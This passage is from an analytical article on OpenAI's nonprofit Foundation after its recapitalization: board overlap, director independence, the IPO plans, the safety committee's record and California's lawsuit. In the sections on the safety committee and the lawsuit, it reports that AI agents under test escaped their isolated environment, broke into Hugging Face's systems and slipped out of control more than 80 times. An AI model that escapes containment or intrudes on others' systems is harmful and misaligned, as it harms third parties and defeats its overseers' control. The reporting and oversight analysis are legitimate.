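The second change would threaten the Foundation's control of the company. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the tax authority's rules, a private foundation and its insiders, such as managers and major donors, generally may not together hold more than 20% of a business's voting stock. The Foundation's ordinary shares alone probably exceed that limit. If the authority measured voting stock by the power to elect directors, the Class N shares would put the Foundation far over it. Critics who want both faster giving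 and firm nonprofit control would therefore risk losing that control in exchange for faster giving.

### The planned share offering

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for an initial public offering. It had not decided on timing and said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to the Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and postponed the offering to 2027, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026).

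EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. It was also seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had not yet completed that round. It had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but lowered both figures when investors were less interested than it had hoped. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's stake would be worth about $275 billion.

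A listing would give the Foundation a public market for selling shares to fund its grants. It would also meet one of the conditions on Amazon's $35 billion, and so cause the rest of that dilution.

The coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose each risk arising from charitable control and what it could cost investors. Aguilar and Bracy, two of its members, want the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI complies. They warn investors about the Foundation's duty to its mission, the undefined scope of the safety rule, and the price of the recapitalization. A court or regulator that found the Foundation's 26% stake too low could order the company to transfer more equity to it, at other shareholders' expense. They also say that California's attorney general confirmed, in reply to a records request, that an investigation of OpenAI was under way.

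Several state attorneys general had separately asked the SEC in May 2026 to scrutinise the offering. They worried that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" once index funds and similar pooled investments included OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*.

The coalition's request could weaken the strong charitable control it wants, because a prospectus that describes this control as a danger to investors may encourage them to demand that the Foundation loosen it. But OpenAI would also have to disclose publicly how it interprets "safety and security" and how many shares the warrant covers, if the SEC considered those facts material.

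## Is the Foundation's board independent of the company it oversees?

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation's strongest power is to replace the company's directors, and these nine hold most of the votes on whether to use it.

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and all but Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, counts eleven Foundation directors.

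| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation directors | 8 | 11 |
| Also on the company's board | 7 | 9 |
| Foundation-only directors | Kolter | Kolter and Christiano |
| Votes for a majority of the whole board | 5 | 6 |
| Votes that Foundation-only directors need from the others | 4 | 4 |

The new appointments changed little. As the last row shows, Kolter needed four dual directors to agree with him in 2025, and he and Christiano together still need four.

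### Christiano's appointment

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* says Christiano joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company, but the Foundation, which appointed him, describes him as a non-voting observer at the company. A full seat there would have left Kolter as the only director who serves on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation says he will recuse himself in that government role from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, but its announcement lists no similar limit on his work for the Foundation.

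He joined with reservations about OpenAI's safety record. In a post reported by InternetUA, citing TechCrunch, he wrote that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

Both states had set a one-year deadline for a second Foundation-only director. Delaware wanted at least two Foundation directors who did not serve on the company's board, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Kolter and Christiano make two. The text that the California Attorney General's Office signed is slightly different, since it asks for "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair. (NFP is its name for the Foundation.)

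If "current" means someone who was a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and one of the seven dual directors should have left the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap. If it means anyone on the board at the deadline, Christiano counts, and OpenAI complied by adding a seat. Even according to the report card, his appointment met the requirement.

### Can directors supervise themselves?

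If the company's board approved a release that the Foundation ought to regard as reckless, the Foundation could replace the directors responsible, but those directors would hold nine of the eleven votes on whether to replace them. They would be in a similar position if the Foundation and the company disagreed about how many engineers the company should lend the Foundation.

Not for Private Gain argued in November 2025 that if dual directors were loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint and remove its board would be "effectively meaningless" as nonprofit control. Its main effect would be to strengthen those directors against big shareholders such as Microsoft. Special voting rights can protect a company's incumbent directors as well as a charity's mission. The group cited a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such rights for the nonprofit as a defence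 against a hostile takeover by Musk.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in October 2025 that nonprofit control was "illusory", because he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values. That was too strong even then, since the board had tried to dismiss Altman two years earlier, and Kolter has since testified that the safety committee delayed releases. Weissman's narrower point, that the arrangement doesn't guarantee independence, is much harder to rebut. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition, which includes more than 60 California civic groups, wants an independent charitable entity to control the nonprofit's assets, according to the Economic Security Project.

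Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission* says that shared directors "avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 misjudged how staff and investors would react, and a board that knows the business well might make decisions that last. But the Foundation could get most of this knowledge of the business without having nine directors who sit on both boards, because Kolter and Christiano already have observer seats.

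The conflict is also weaker on safety than on other subjects, at least in law, because the mission-only rule gives a director who sits on both boards the same goal in each role. Such a director still faces the ordinary difficulty of judging their own earlier decisions. On prices, lobbying or the terms of a share sale, the director's duties differ between the two roles.

The Foundation was the party to the California memorandum, but a deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, part of the for-profit business, signed for it. This small detail suggests that the two bodies worked closely together when they separated their roles on paper. Not for Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

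### Who counts as independent?

In June 2026, OpenAI described all of the Foundation's eight directors at the time except Altman as independent. Taylor has called the structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Independence here mostly means independence from management, so a director who serves on both boards can still count as independent.

Altman, as a manager, can't count towards the independent majority that the California memorandum requires on the company's board. For everyone else, the answer depends on how that board judges their outside interests. Not for Private Gain lists commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the nine:

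| Director | Tie |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
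| David Vélez | Head of Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Head of BNY, an OpenAI customer |

If none of these ties matters, eight of the nine directors are independent. If they all matter, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman are independent, two short of a majority. So whether OpenAI meets this condition depends on how the company's board judges the independence of its own members.

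The ties aren't equally worrying. BNY presumably wants OpenAI's products to be good and cheap, and it could buy from someone else. A director who owns part of an OpenAI supplier has a more direct conflict, because they gain when OpenAI spends more with that supplier.

Directors' financial interests in OpenAI's suppliers drew attention during the Musk trial. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the California memorandum, when Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held Cerebras shares. The report card values Altman's stake in Helion, a fusion energy company that was discussing power sales to OpenAI, at about $1.7 billion. His stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI total more than $2 billion. The report card also counts Sierra's status as an OpenAI "Frontier Partner"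 against Taylor.

The card calls this "a pattern of self-dealing" but includes no replies from the people concerned. A company can properly buy from a business that a director partly owns if the director discloses the interest, disinterested colleagues make the decision and the price is fair. The card doesn't show who approved the Cerebras contract or whether Altman and D'Angelo took part. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing that information. According to Not for Private Gain, as of September 2026 OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy or confirmed who sat on the company's three committees of independent directors. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation.

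### What has the safety committee done?

The Foundation's independence matters most on the safety committee, where dual directors probably also outnumber the others. *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the committee had four members in November 2025 and that all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. Altman had left the committee the year before. If nobody else has joined or left since November 2025, Christiano's arrival means the committee has three dual directors and two members who sit only on the Foundation's board.

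Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could request delays until the company put certain safeguards in place, but he wouldn't say whether it had ever done so. At the Musk trial in May 2026, however, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted in Not for Private Gain. He said that the committee's requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back.

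This is the best public evidence that the committee exercises real oversight. It would be stronger with details of which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it hasn't yet asked for anything that would seriously hurt the business.

Three later events tested the committee, and its part in each is largely unknown.

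In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. Not for Private Gain could not establish whether staff had told the committee about earlier containment failures, or whether the committee had any say in letting the tests continue. If it knew about the failures, its judgment is in question, and if it didn't, Kolter's right to see what the company's directors see was not enough to keep it informed. The committee's best-documented power is over releases, and these agents were still in testing.

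The release of Astra in early September was a more conventional test. OpenAI had decided that Astra had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and had paused some of its training and evaluation while it strengthened security. OpenAI was supposed to update its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, before any model reached that level. It had promised to review the framework at least once a year but had last revised it in April 2025. When Not for Private Gain wrote in September, OpenAI had announced a further update but not completed it.

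The committee had the final say on releasing Astra, according to InternetUA, so it presumably allowed the release. No public account gives its reasons or any conditions it imposed. TechCrunch asked OpenAI what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the incidents and got no answer. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then complained that OpenAI had released Astra without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The committee is supposed to oversee such practices, but that doesn't show whether it knew of the omission.

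Later in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Her explanation suggests that the decision came from the company's own process, but the committee may have insisted on it, endorsed it or merely heard about it.

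### Staff and budget

A few part-time directors can't check the work of thousands of employees without help. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. By September 2026, Not for Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, and OpenAI had published no budget for the committee. The Foundation's known hires work on grants and general operations.

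Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial supports the impression that oversight has come second. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is a strange description of a body whose committee can overrule the company on safety, although Taylor was answering a question about research, and an overseer doesn't need its own research laboratory.

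The California memorandum obliges the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs. It does not expressly require the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly, although the report card claims it does. If the committee lacks staff because the Foundation never asked for them, the company hasn't necessarily broken this term. The better criticism is that the Foundation's directors may be neglecting their right to request these resources, which could raise a question about their duty to the mission.

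### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. On 16 November he sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight, ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safeguards.

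According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. CyberScoop had asked OpenAI for comment when it published Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). In August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models bypassed their isolation controls and said it was tightening internet access and adding monitoring.

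Bonta sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for breach of the memorandum. Those laws allow penalties that the memorandum doesn't, although $2,500 per violation is small for OpenAI. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000. A court might count many more, and the state also wants it to order OpenAI to change its practices and to order the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

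The complaint's introduction treats the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI" and doesn't separate what the Foundation's directors knew from what the company's managers did. That distinction is the most relevant one for judging the directors' independence. If the case goes to trial, evidence about the committee's role may become public. The accusation of obstruction is also awkward for the Foundation, because the memorandum's regular meetings were meant to give the attorney general timely information about OpenAI's operations.

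### How did the first year measure up?

In November 2025 Not for Private Gain named five signs that would show whether OpenAI was using the new structure to advance its mission. By autumn 2026 the public evidence looked like this:

| Sign to look for | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Dual directors take both duties seriously | Unknown, since OpenAI hasn't described how they separate their roles |
| A new independent Foundation director with relevant expertise | Christiano, appointed in September |
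| An independent, qualified chief executive for the Foundation | None appointed by early September |
| Staff and experts for the safety committee | No public evidence of either |
| More openness | The warrant's terms and the committee's founding resolution remained unpublished in September |

The group's September review of 20 state conditions was more favourable to OpenAI than this table might suggest. The group rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, where outsiders could see no sign of a breach but couldn't confirm compliance. It called three potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule on safety, the resources for the Foundation and the independent majority on the company's board. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Christiano's appointment, just after the review, dealt with one of these four. Another was the company's first annual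 report on its progress towards the mission, which OpenAI had not yet published.

The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher. It is probably the work of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that sent Bonta a letter in 2026, because it refers to a May 2026 letter to him as its own. It is best read as one side's grading, and some of its claims are imprecise. It says OpenAI removed safety from its mission, but the word "safely" disappeared from a tax return covering 2024, and the Foundation's certificate of incorporation didn't change. It also says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but by its own account this happened over roughly two years, a period that began well before the October 2025 restructuring.

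On the board, the card concludes that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". That is a reasonable criticism of the overlap. The card's complaint that Christiano arrived "at the last minute" is less fair, because the Foundation appointed him about seven weeks before the deadline.
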